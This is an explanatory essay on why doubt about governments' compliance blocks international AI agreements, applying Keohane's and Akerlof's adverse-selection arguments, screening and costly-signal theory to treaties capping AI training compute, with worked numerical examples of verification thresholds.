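# How doubt about governments' commitments blocks international agreements, and how AI agreements could be verified

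## What governments cannot see about each other's promises

A government that cannot tell whether another will keep its promises may turn down an agreement that would have benefited both. The political scientist Robert Keohane gave an economic explanation of this problem in the 1980s. The problem has come up again with proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI).

Suppose two governments whose companies lead in AI both believe that the next generation of systems could be dangerous, and both would be safer if nobody built it yet. A draft treaty would cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. Both governments gain if both comply, but if one secretly exceeds the cap, the other falls behind in a technology it regards as a source of military and economic power. Neither government signs because it can't tell whether the other would comply.

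A government may refuse to sign a treaty even when it thinks the other side will probably comply. Suppose, for illustration, that it values mutual restraint at 10, the absence of a treaty at 0, and being the only one to comply at −30. If it estimates the chance that the other side complies at p, signing is worth 10p − 30(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.75. A government that puts the chance at 70 per cent would therefore refuse. The other government may reason the same way and refuse too, even if both would have complied. Wagman (2026) states in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained.

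*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a case of this kind, with a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops alone, the follower catches up in 12 months. It needs more than six because most of its early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and there is less of this to gain as the gap closes. If both pause and continue only safety research, each does better than in a race. The figures come from an illustrative scenario with assumed national payoffs, so they are better evidence of the mechanism than of its size. The model also includes an incentive to cheat, which the simple sum leaves out. Even in a pause that benefits both countries, each would gain by advancing secretly, and each knows this about the other.

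### Promises without a court

Commercial partners have similar doubts but trade anyway, in large part because courts can enforce their contracts. A buyer can sue a supplier that fails to deliver, and the state will seize the supplier's assets if the supplier refuses to pay. Governments have no such enforcer, and UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes what they have instead. The International Court of Justice can usually hear a dispute over an arms treaty only if both parties consent, although some states have accepted its jurisdiction in general. General Assembly resolutions carry political weight but no legal force. The Security Council can bind every member state, but any permanent member, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

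Under a treaty between two states, complaints typically go to a joint commission, which meets in private and deadlocks if the two sides cannot agree. After that, the injured party can only act on its own, up to leaving the treaty. Withdrawal ends its obligations, but it cannot recover the time it lost by complying while the other side did not. Each government therefore has to judge for itself whether the other will keep its promise, both before and after signing.

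### Intentions, ability and conduct

A government may not know what the other party to an agreement intends, what it can deliver, or what it does after signing.

A government signing an agreement knows its own plans but has no simple way of showing them, since a government that meant to cheat would profess the same good faith. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other cannot observe. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from an Oxford-led group, excludes declarations of intent from the agreements it covers for this reason. Outsiders cannot check a belief or a purpose, though they can in principle check whether a government follows a rule about where certain physical objects may be. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise examines how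 broad governance goals can become concrete claims that another country could check.

Even a government that signs an AI agreement sincerely may fail to keep it, because private companies do most of the leading work and the government may be unable to control them. Lee and Hedlin observe in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that even the channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 would need information that neither country's companies now supply. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. President Trump and six of these companies signed an accord the same month, but as Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out, nothing in it legally compels the signatories to do anything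 differently. The Chinese government has wide powers over its technology firms, but several agencies share those powers and no central body specialises in AI safety.

A government's ability to keep its promise is also hidden information, and the government itself may not know whether it has that ability. A ministry that has never audited a large data centre cannot say how well it would do so, and its partner would remain uncertain even if the ministry were completely candid. A committed government, one that both intends to keep the agreement and is able to, may therefore not know that it is committed.

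Governments may hide what they do after signing an agreement, a problem economists call moral hazard. A government that signed in good faith may still be tempted to advance in secret once its rival has stopped. Unlike intentions, conduct leaves traces, such as buildings, power lines, chip purchases and staff, but these are only weak evidence of what a government intends. If inspectors find more chips than a government declared, the state may be running a secret programme, or a company may have hidden the chips from its own government as well. UNIDIR lists distinguishing deliberate breaches from unintentional ones among the tasks of a treaty's compliance process. The distinction matters because a government that failed to control a company may need help, while one that lied gives the others a reason to leave the treaty.

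### Watching, judging and responding

A government complies with an agreement when it does what it agreed to do. The terms for checking compliance are loose in everyday use, but examples from arms control show the differences between them.

Since 1991 the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms has invited all member states to report each year how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons they imported and exported. The register has no procedure for checking the figures, but anyone can compare one state's declared exports with another's declared imports.

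Monitoring means gathering data about what a government does. For example, seismic stations record the tremors from underground nuclear tests. A tremor alone doesn't prove that a test took place, since earthquakes cause tremors too.

Verification uses such data to judge compliance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could x-ray a missile canister to determine what type of missile it held. The x-ray image was the data, and verification was the finding that the missile was or was not a banned type. The two sides set the machine's resolution so that the image would not reveal sensitive design details.

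Enforcement is the response to a breach, and evidence of a breach does not guarantee it. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq and authorised force to make it give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But when the United States showed the Council satellite images in 1993 to support its charge that North Korea was violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Council took no action on the violation.

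Hotlines and advance notifications are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that give rivals more information about each other without limiting or verifying anything. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) places the planned US-China incident channel in this category.

Harack and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why an agreement needs both verification and enforcement. In this game, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. If they play only once, both cheat, but repeated play can support cooperation, provided each player can detect the other's cheating and expects to be punished in later rounds for its own. Even fairly impatient players can cooperate if the rounds come quickly, because a cheater gains only until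 the next check.

Detection that comes too late is therefore worth little. UNIDIR's handbook judges a verification system by whether it has a reasonable chance of finding a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks, and proposes to make violations many times more costly, for instance by stretching a prohibited training run to more than a hundred times its normal length. The technical literature gives less attention to what should happen to a government that gets caught. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms for AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and leaves open what response would deter a violation.

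Governments do not always insist on being able to check each other's compliance. Harack and colleagues recall that negotiators took decades to solve the verification problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that states would not agree to the treaty until they had. The Biological Weapons Convention, however, has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought it unlikely that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government can accept more doubt when a hidden breach would do it less harm. Harack and colleagues expect governments to demand robust checks in any major AI agreement if AI matters as much to national power as both Washington and Beijing now believe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reaches a similar view on the grounds that one-sided restraint would put a country at a strategic disadvantage.

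### Why AI agreements count chips

An AI model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly, using large amounts of data. Developers then refine the model's behaviour, which is called fine-tuning, and run it to produce outputs, which is called inference. They do most of this work on specialised chips in data centres, which supply the chips with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. The processing capacity these chips provide is called compute.

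Data and algorithms are harder to control than chips, the third main input to an AI model, because people can copy them and a government can hardly prove that it has kept no copy. Chips are physical and finite, so inspectors can count them. The more of the known stock a government can account for, the fewer chips remain for a secret training run. This accounting fails if a country manufactures chips in secret. The chips and facilities that a government has reported under an agreement are its declared capacity, and those it has not reported are its hidden capacity.

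Training also has the largest footprint of any stage. When Harack and colleagues wrote, creating the largest models took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. But someone with a copy of published weights could make small changes to a model and run it on a modest scale on ordinary consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. Verifying a limit that applies only after the weights exist therefore means watching far more places.

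Compute is still an imperfect proxy for what models can do, which is what governments worry about. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same chips. Developers can split one training run across several data centres, so monitoring only the largest sites may miss it. The best consumer graphics chips also come close to specialised ones in performance. Newer models get more of their ability from computation during inference, which a cap on training does not limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is based on a draft treaty that tries to fill the gap by also prohibiting some research, but research is much harder to count than chips.

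Such limits also become less secure over time. In Gan's scenario, the stock of compute keeps doubling every six months while both countries comply with a pause. If the trailing country broke the pause at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later, it would need less than six. Even if inspectors detected the later violation just as quickly, the other country would have much less time to respond.

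### Four views of the obstacle

Scholars disagree about what stops agreements. In Keohane's account, the obstacle is doubt. Governments that would have kept a good agreement never conclude it because they cannot tell reliable partners from unreliable ones. Theorists of costly signals reply that a committed government can remove the doubt by doing something that an uncommitted one would find too burdensome. Others hold that the obstacle is incentives, and that governments that understood each other perfectly would still refuse agreements or break them whenever they could gain by cheating. Still others think inspection could resolve the doubt but reveals too much, since a rival that sees enough to confirm compliance may also learn where the inspected country is weak.

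## The argument that doubt alone can stop a good agreement

Keohane took his explanation from an economics article about used cars, George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). (In American slang, a lemon is a car that turns out to be defective.) Akerlof showed that when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, trade can stop altogether, even if the goods are worth more to the buyers than to their owners. Keohane claims that good agreements between governments can fail for the same reason.

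### Why no car sells at any price

In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 (worthless) to 2 (the best). An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. A car of quality 1 is therefore worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and both would be better off if it sold at any price in between. The same is true of every car that isn't worthless.

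Owners know how good their cars are because they have driven them for a while. Buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. They cannot tell a good car from a bad one, so all cars sell at the same price.

Suppose that price is 1. Owners of cars with quality above 1 keep them, because the cars are worth more than 1 to them. The quality of the cars on sale then ranges evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. A car of that quality is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1.

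A lower price does not help. At 0.8, owners of cars better than 0.8 drop out, the average quality falls to 0.4, and the average car is worth 0.6 to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, the average quality on sale is p/2, which a buyer values at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Above 2, every owner is willing to sell, but the average quality stays at 1 and buyers will pay no more than 1.5, so no car sells at any price.

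The collapse can also happen in steps. Buyers might begin by offering 1.5, what an average car is worth to them. Owners of the best quarter then withdraw. The average quality of the remaining cars is 0.75, so buyers cut their offer to 1.125, and the next-best owners withdraw too. Each round lowers the offer by a quarter, and after ten rounds it is below 0.1. Economists use the term adverse selection when terms set for an average partner drive away the good partners and leave the bad ones. Here it results from buyers' doubt about the worth of what sellers offer, which Akerlof calls quality uncertainty.

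If buyers could see each car's quality and had enough money, every car would be sold, and each sale would create an average gain of half a unit. Akerlof counts the loss of this gain as a cost of dishonesty, along with the more familiar losses of cheated buyers. In his example nobody buys a car, so no buyer is cheated, and the whole cost is the gain that honest sales would have created.

The result depends on the numbers. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, every car could sell at a price of 2, because even an average car would be worth more than that to a buyer. Trade also recovers if an inspector keeps the worst cars off the market. If every car with a quality below 1 were excluded, the rest would average 1.5 and be worth 2.25 to a buyer. Buyers would then be willing to pay 2, which is enough for even the owner of the best car to sell. They would still not know the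 quality of any particular car, only that it was at least 1.

Akerlof chose cars because they are easy to understand, and did not claim that the example was realistic. His evidence comes from other markets. Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance, and he asked why insurers did not charge them more. He argued that higher premiums put off healthy applicants and attract those who expect to fall ill. In a 1956 survey, 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, against 31 per cent of those over 65. Akerlof claimed only that such figures did not contradict his argument. They support little more than that, because most medical insurance came through group schemes tied to employment, so retirement alone would have lowered coverage.

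His account of rural credit in India is closer to the problem governments face. Village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50 per cent interest, while large city banks charged between 6 and 10. Akerlof argued that an outsider who borrowed from a bank and lent in the village at a rate in between would lose money despite the margin, because he would attract mostly borrowers who were bad risks. The moneylender could stay in business because he knew his clients personally or had easy ways of making them pay.

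### From borrowers to governments

Keohane first applied this reasoning to governments in the article *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) and developed it in the book *After Hegemony* (1984). The book draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who had argued that when one party harms another, the two can often bargain their way to the best outcome without a government's help. Keohane illustrates this with a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the factory has the right to pollute, the laundry can pay it an amount between the two to stop, and both come out ahead.

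Keohane argues that governments can fail to settle their conflicts in the same way even when an agreement would serve them all. Coase's result requires clear rules of legal liability, perfect information and bargaining that costs nothing, and none of these conditions holds in world politics. A failure to agree therefore doesn't prove that governments' interests are fundamentally opposed. International institutions help prevent such failures, and Keohane regards supplying information as the most important way they do so.

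Keohane divides the information problem into three parts. The first is information asymmetry, the position of the car buyer. He describes this as more than a shortage of facts, because both sides know before any deal that one of them knows more and could use it to deceive the other. Talking does not solve the problem, just as a buyer learns little from a long conversation with a used-car salesman. A government would need to learn how strongly its partner wants the agreement and whether the partner would keep it if circumstances became unfavorable.

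The second part is moral hazard. Keohane stresses that an agreement can encourage the conduct it was meant to prevent. People may take less care of insured property, and large banks may make riskier loans if they expect a central bank to rescue them.

The third part, irresponsibility, concerns governments that make promises in good faith but cannot keep them. The 1982 article groups these governments with deceivers, while the book treats deception separately, as a problem of asymmetric information. The book's later arrangement is more useful for thinking about AI, because a government that overestimates its control over its own companies isn't hiding anything.

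Irresponsibility also leads to a form of adverse selection. Keohane observes that the countries keenest to join an agreement are likely to be those that expect to get more out of it than they put in. If governments agree to share research, weak states with little to contribute have more reason to join than strong ones, and the scheme fails without the strong ones. A government's eagerness to sign is therefore poor evidence that it will be a good partner.

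### The price of being closed

This doubt hurts some governments more than others. If a government makes decisions in secret and forbids its officials to talk frankly with foreign colleagues, outsiders have little to judge it by. Keohane argues that prospective partners will discount the value of any agreement with such a government because they are uncertain about it. Even a fully committed government can have this problem, like the owner of an excellent car who cannot show buyers that it is excellent.

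Public facts about a government only partly resolve other governments' doubts about it. Keohane argues that governments, like the village moneylender, have to know their partners, not just know about them. He adds that an open government can become harder to understand when an issue grows important in domestic politics and political appointees take it over from career officials. Other governments then see more risk in cooperating, whatever the policy makers intend.

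Keohane concedes that openness has drawbacks. American officials complained that constant leaks put their government at a disadvantage against its rivals. Openness can also reduce doubt about a government's intentions but expose internal disputes, and outsiders who see these may decide that its leaders cannot carry out what they agree to, however sincere they are. Keohane still thinks that open governments have an advantage that closed ones cannot copy, but he derived this view from the theory. The 1982 article offers it as a basis for hypotheses for later research to test.

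### A treaty that loses its better partner

A hypothetical treaty shows how this kind of discount can prevent an agreement. Government A is considering a treaty with government B that would limit AI training, with no way to check compliance. Compared with having no treaty, A gains 4 if B complies and loses 6 if B cheats. B knows whether it is committed to complying, but A does not. If A puts the chance that B is committed at p, signing is worth 4p − 6(1 − p) to A, or 10p − 6. A therefore needs to be at least 60 per cent confident that B is committed before it signs.

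Suppose A is only 50 per cent confident. Signing is then worth −1 to A, so it asks B for a concession worth 1, such as giving up a trade advantage that both value equally. With the concession, A expects to break even, which is the least it will accept.

B is either committed or uncommitted, so no government matches the average for which the terms look reasonable. A committed B would lose something by actually restraining itself, so the treaty is worth only 0.8 to it. After a concession of 1, it would be 0.2 worse off than with no treaty, so it leaves the talks. An uncommitted B plans to advance in secret while A holds back, which makes the treaty worth 6 to it. It would still gain 5 after the concession, so it stays.

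A can also work out that only an uncommitted B would accept the terms, so it knows that if B accepts, A will lose 6 and get back 1. A therefore refuses to sign. If B was committed, the two governments have missed a joint gain of 4.8, even though both may have judged the situation correctly.

A and B would have agreed to the treaty if A had been slightly more confident. A needs a concession of 6 − 10p, and a committed B will give up at most 0.8, so they can reach a deal only if A's confidence is at least 52 per cent. At 55 per cent, A asks for 0.5, and a committed B accepts because it keeps 0.3. Between 52 and 60 per cent, A's doubt makes the terms worse for B but doesn't prevent a deal.

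A cannot save the treaty by asking for more. A larger concession would better compensate A for the risk, but the committed B has already rejected a smaller one. A term would help only if it burdened an uncommitted government more than a committed one, and a plain concession burdens both equally. B could instead prove its commitment by doing something a cheater would find too burdensome. A could also learn more about B or limit the damage B can do.

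### Reputation, rules and proof

Markets have developed several ways to reduce buyers' doubts about quality. Akerlof mentions guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller; brand names, which let disappointed customers punish a firm by buying elsewhere; and licences for doctors, lawyers and barbers. Keohane gives the example of an established car dealer, who loses later customers in the same town if he sells a bad car. Buyers will therefore pay a dealer more than they would pay a stranger who advertised in the newspaper.

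A government that breaks an agreement damages its reputation and finds the next agreement harder to get. Keohane thinks this is a stronger reason to comply than the threat of direct retaliation, which also harms the government that carries it out. When he wrote, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade agreement, had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and without effect. He thinks fear of setting a bad example is an even weaker reason, because everyone shares the resulting damage, while a bad reputation hurts only the government that earned it.

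This remedy is much weaker against secret violations. In a footnote, Keohane reports the legal scholar Philip Heymann's point that reputation gives governments a reason to keep agreements only when others can see a breach and respond to it. A government that expects to hide a training run does not expect its reputation to suffer. Governments also have no past conduct to judge each other by on a new subject such as limits on AI training.

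Keohane's main remedy is the international regime, a set of principles, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in a particular area. The trade regime, for example, centred on GATT. Clear rules give governments a standard for judging each other's conduct. An international secretariat can give all members the same information, and officials who deal with each other every week learn a lot about what the other side is likely to do. Regimes also link issues, so a government caught cheating on one may lose cooperation on others.

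Keohane argues that linking issues works best when there are many of them and each is a small part of the whole. A country that cheats on tariffs for nuts and bolts risks a large trading relationship for a small gain. The same reasoning suggests that linking issues would be less effective at deterring cheating on an AI treaty. If a government believed that a secret lead in AI would outweigh everything else it could lose, the threat to withdraw cooperation elsewhere would not stop it.

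A regime also has to exist before it can reduce doubt, and doubt makes regimes hard to create. Keohane accepts this and argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to set up. In his account, the leading monetary and trade institutions began under American dominance after the Second World War, and the International Energy Agency followed a sudden oil crisis. These are economic cases. A government that trusts the wrong partner in trade can usually change course after losing some money, but a government that limits its weapons may not have time to recover from the same mistake.

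*Trust but Verify* (Abbott, 1993) applies similar theory to arms control, analysing the treaty provisions that govern the production of information. For *Information and International Agreements*, Raustiala (2010) coded nearly 200 treaties to find out why some do more than others to provide information about how their members perform. The study starts from the premise that a lack of such information is often a major barrier to cooperation. This supports the view that the problem is common, but the study does not measure how many treaties the problem has prevented.

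Keohane points to an earlier argument about nuclear war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asks how the United States could convince Soviet leaders who feared a surprise attack that it was not launching one. A truthful denial would not be enough, because an attacker would deny it too. "There has to be some way of authenticating certain facts," Schelling writes, meaning facts about where each side's forces are. The United States would have to show that its forces were in no position to exploit Soviet restraint. Soviet leaders still could not see American intentions, but these would matter less if the United States lacked the means to act on hostile ones.

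Schelling uses this to distinguish between inspection that finds the truth when a government is trying to hide it and inspection that lets a government reveal the truth convincingly when it wants to. A legal system, similarly, might help innocent people establish their innocence as well as catch the guilty. The two purposes can require different equipment. Radar that detects every aircraft trying to slip past is very hard to build. It may be easier to design radar that pilots can deliberately fly in front of to show the other side where they are.

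Schelling expects that in a crisis neither side wants, both will wish for a monitoring system that nobody can cheat, so that each can submit to it and be believed. A government that enters treaty talks intending to comply has the same interest, so it should prefer strict inspection to weak inspection unless the burden outweighs what it gains from the treaty.

Schelling warns, however, that governments have less urgent reasons to volunteer evidence during routine policing of arms limits than in a crisis, so inspectors rely mostly on finding no signs of cheating. He therefore recommends building more inspection capacity than an agreement needs, so that inspectors and their communication lines are already in place if a crisis makes both sides anxious to prove something quickly.

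### How much inspection the treaty needs

If we add inspectors to the invented treaty, we can calculate how good they must be. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that they discover cheating in time to prevent the harm. A loses nothing if they succeed and 6, as before, if they fail. If A is 50 per cent confident that B is committed, signing is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6(1 − d) = 3d − 1 to A. A can therefore sign without any concession from B once d reaches one-third, so a committed B keeps its full 0.8.

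Inspectors who miss two violations out of three sound inadequate, yet here they are enough. They tell A nothing in advance about whether B is committed. They make a bad partner less harmful, which raises the value of a gamble that was already close to acceptable. When A starts out with more doubt, it needs much better inspection:

| A's confidence that B is committed | Concession A needs without inspection | Would a committed B accept it? | Detection probability at which A signs without a concession |
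|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | Yes | 0% |
| 55% | 0.5 | Yes | 19% |
| 50% | 1 | No | 33% |
| 40% | 2 | No | 56% |
| 20% | 4 | No | 83% |

So far, a cheater loses nothing if caught. Now suppose B loses 6, perhaps through sanctions, if inspectors catch it cheating. An uncommitted B then expects to gain 6(1 − d) − 6d, or 6 − 12d, which is negative once d exceeds one-half, so it no longer wants to sign. Economists call this screening, which here means setting terms that make governments planning to cheat choose to stay out. This is the reverse of Akerlof's car market, because the terms drive away the bad partner instead of the good one.

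Once screening works, A's initial confidence hardly matters. If A is 20 per cent confident and there is no penalty, it needs inspectors who catch 83 per cent of violations. With the penalty, slightly more than 50 per cent is enough, because B would then sign only if it planned to comply. Some governments that would otherwise have cheated might also sign and comply, which would be just as good for A. Chayes (2006), in *Arms Control and Verification*, names reassurance and deterrence as the two critical functions of verification. In this example, reassurance begins at a detection probability of one-third and deterrence at one-half.

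The second threshold depends on the penalty. If an uncommitted government loses F when inspectors catch it cheating, it stays out only when d exceeds 6/(6 + F). Halving the penalty to 3 raises the threshold to two-thirds, and doubling it to 12 lowers it to one-third. With no penalty, an uncommitted government signs unless detection is certain, because being caught leaves it no worse off than before. A penalty also deters only if governments expect it to be enforced. The Security Council's inaction over North Korea in 1993 gave later violators some reason to expect that they might go unpunished.

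Screening also does not remove irresponsible governments. A government that wrongly believes it can control its companies does not think of itself as a cheater, so the penalty will not deter it from joining. A still needs inspection that limits the harm from such partners.

Penalties can also drive away the partners A wants. If inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse a compliant government, a committed B risks losing 6 even though it complied. It gains only 0.8 from the treaty, so it leaves if it expects a false accusation with a probability above about 13 per cent. With a penalty of 12, it leaves if that probability is above about 7 per cent. A harsher penalty therefore deters more cheating but requires more accurate inspectors.

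If the burden of inspection on a committed B exceeds 0.8, B will again refuse to sign. Suppose the burden is 1, inspectors catch 40 per cent of violations, and the penalty is again 6. A committed B would lose 0.2 by signing. An uncommitted B would expect to gain 1.2 from cheating, or 0.2 after subtracting the burden of inspection. Inspection would then recreate the problem it was meant to solve, because only an uncommitted B would gain by signing. A committed partner is worth 4 to A, so A could compensate B for expense and disruption, but it could not so easily compensate B for secrets the inspectors learned.

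### Where governments differ from used cars

These calculations assume that only A has doubts about the other side. That is true of a car sale, where the seller no longer depends on the buyer once the payment clears, but two governments signing a treaty each depend on what the other does. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines how small initial fears might grow when each side fears what the other fears. Something similar could happen with a treaty. Suppose A is 70 per cent confident that B is committed, which is above the 60 per cent it needs. A also suspects that a committed B would have a one in five chance of keeping a secret reserve of chips because it doubts A. The chance of full compliance is then 56 per cent, and A refuses to sign if it regards such a reserve as no better than cheating. B may reach the same conclusion about A.

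One advantage of two-way doubt is that each government wants to inspect the other, so they can trade access. A car buyer has nothing comparable to offer the seller in return for an inspection.

Another difference is that treaties have no market price. Akerlof's buyers face thousands of cars at one going rate, while A has a single possible partner and negotiates the terms. The argument still holds with one buyer and one seller. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes a problem, devised by William Samuelson and Max Bazerman, in which one firm bids for another. In the version in Collins's *Bounded awareness*, the target is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 a share and would be worth 50 per cent more to the bidder. If the target knows its own value and accepts any bid that covers it, a bid of $60 succeeds only when the shares are worth $60 or less, which makes them worth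 $30 on average and $45 to the bidder. An accepted bid of any size up to $100 loses a quarter of its value on average, just as in the car market.

Treaties allow a wider choice of terms than car sales do. Akerlof's buyers can only raise or lower a price, which is worth the same to every seller. Negotiators can look for terms, such as inspection, that burden a government planning to cheat more than one planning to comply. The complete collapse in the car example should therefore be less common among governments that can negotiate over more than a concession.

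The probabilities are also much harder to estimate than those for cars. A buyer could in principle learn from repair records what share of used cars are lemons. Nobody has a comparable record of governments facing the same treaty in the same circumstances, and a government's commitment may change with its leaders. *The politics of verification*, a SIPRI study of arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, treats both the adequacy of verification and trust between the parties as political and subjective judgements, which groups with different interests will make differently. Two ministries in the same capital could accept the calculations above and still disagree about whether A's confidence was 40 or 60 per cent. Thresholds such as one-third and one-half show how the parts of the problem are related, but they can't serve as targets for a real inspection system.

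The comparison with cars can be most misleading when people use it to explain any agreement that fails for lack of trust. A government that refuses an agreement because it thinks its partner will probably cheat simply mistrusts that partner. Adverse selection also requires committed partners to withdraw because of the terms that doubt has produced. Keohane moves quickly from mistrust to adverse selection. He argues that partners will discount a closed government's promises and that some good agreements will fail as a result, but he gives no example of a committed government leaving because the discount was too large.

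Mistrust without such withdrawals can even produce stronger treaties. *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)information Environment Part I*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, says that mistrust between rivals can lead to detailed agreements with strong verification, whereas complete distrust keeps them from finding common ground. A government facing simple mistrust can often reassure its partner by accepting stricter terms. Under adverse selection, stricter terms help only if they burden cheaters more than committed governments. If A responds to its doubts by demanding another concession, a partner that would have kept the treaty is the most likely to object.

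## The argument that governments can prove their commitment by costly acts

In the invented treaty, a committed B left the talks because A's doubt had made the terms worse for B than no treaty. Theorists of costly signals would say that B gave up too early, because it could have sent a costly signal before any inspector arrived. A costly signal is an act so burdensome that only a committed government would take it. A would then have known that B was committed and would not have needed a concession.

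Signaling is attractive because B can do it alone, whereas screening depends on terms that A sets. Two rivals may take years to agree on inspection, but either can pass a law or disband a tank division without the other's consent.

### The cost has to fall on the cheater

The economist Michael Spence used hiring to show when a signal is believable. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. A degree teaches nothing useful, but earning it takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in pay for able workers and 1.5 for the others. If employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, a degree raises pay by 1, so able workers gain 0.25 by earning one, while the others would lose 0.5. Only able workers therefore enrol, and employers can rely on the degree as a sign of ability. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes Spence's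 condition that the signal must have "a cost that varies with product quality".

Hiring is an easy case because the degree brings every graduate the same rise in pay, whereas the treaty is worth 0.8 to a committed B and 6 to an uncommitted one. Suppose B tries to prove its commitment by burning resources, meaning it spends money on something of no use to it. A committed B will spend at most 0.8, and a cheater could match that and still be 5.2 ahead. If B burned 3, A should conclude that B was a cheater, since a committed government would not gain enough from the treaty to cover the expense. To separate the two, an act must burden a cheater at least seven and a half times as heavily as a committed government.

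However, A may not need a signal that every committed government would send and no uncommitted one would. If A is 50 per cent confident that the other government is committed and needs to be 60 per cent confident, a signal that all committed governments would send is enough as long as a third of uncommitted ones would not send it. If A starts at 20 per cent, five-sixths of uncommitted governments would have to be unwilling to send it. Weak signals can therefore change A's decision when A is already almost confident enough, but they do little between governments that deeply distrust each other.

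### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their words believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they do not follow through. The usual example of tying hands is making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for breaking.

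Burning resources is a sunk cost, and it fails in the treaty because committed governments and cheaters lose the same amount. Tying hands can work because a government that keeps its word does not expect to suffer the penalty. Suppose B's leaders make a public pledge and would lose 20 if anyone exposed a violation, and the chance of exposure is one in four. A cheater expects to gain 4.5 (6 × 0.75) and lose 5 (20 × 0.25), so it does not sign. A committed B suffers the penalty only if someone wrongly convinces the public that it cheated. If the chance of that is 2 per cent, its expected loss is 0.4, half of what it gains from the treaty.

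Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, uses the same distinction to separate signalling from commitment. Money a government has already spent does not change what it will want to do next year, but a pledge it would suffer for breaking does. A government that ties its hands with such a pledge both reveals something about itself and makes cheating less attractive.

Like any penalty for cheating, tied hands depend on detection. If the chance of exposure were one in five instead of one in four, the cheater would expect to come out 0.8 ahead and would sign. Signals can therefore reduce the need for inspectors, but someone must still be able to discover a violation, whether a journalist, an employee or a foreign intelligence service. Openness can itself be a signal, because an honest government that lets outsiders into its laboratories puts up with some leaks and embarrassment, while a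 cheater that does so risks its whole secret programme. Keohane's open governments already have this advantage.

Quek adds two mechanisms to Fearon's. Instalment costs are those a government will pay in the future whatever happens, as the United States does when it keeps nuclear weapons at bases abroad. Quek estimates that a base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year to maintain. Reducible costs are more like a deposit, which a government pays at the start and recovers if it keeps its word. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while the other kinds of cost did so only when they were high. A deposit would suit an AI treaty because a committed government would lose only the temporary use of its money. However, a government that cheated without being caught would also recover its deposit.

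### Small steps between distrustful governments

In these examples, only B has to convince anyone. The political scientist Andrew Kydd considered how two governments that doubt each other could begin to cooperate. In a 2000 article and a 2005 book, he argued that they should start with something small.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes Kydd's model with simple numbers. Two governments meet twice, first over a minor matter and then over a major one. In the major round, a committed government gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits its partner. An uncommitted government gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits its partner. Either kind gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if its partner exploits it. The minor round has the same payoffs on a smaller scale.

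Suppose each government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is committed. Neither would risk the major agreement straight away, because with these payoffs a committed government needs 50 per cent confidence. Now suppose there is a minor round first, worth half as much as the major one, and committed governments cooperate in the major round only with a partner that cooperated in the minor one. A committed government then expects a payoff of 0.2 from cooperating in the minor round and 0.1 from holding back. An uncommitted government expects 0.2 from cheating in the minor round and 0.1 from cooperating in it so that it can cheat in the major one. Each government's first move therefore reveals whether it is committed.

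This works only if the first step is the right size. If it were worth a tenth of the major agreement, an uncommitted government would cooperate for a chance at the larger gain. If it were worth nine-tenths, a committed government would be too afraid of exploitation to cooperate. With the payoffs above, the first step must be worth between 40 and 67 per cent of the major agreement. Kydd's most hopeful result is that a workable range exists however little the two sides trust each other, since more distrust only calls for a smaller first step.

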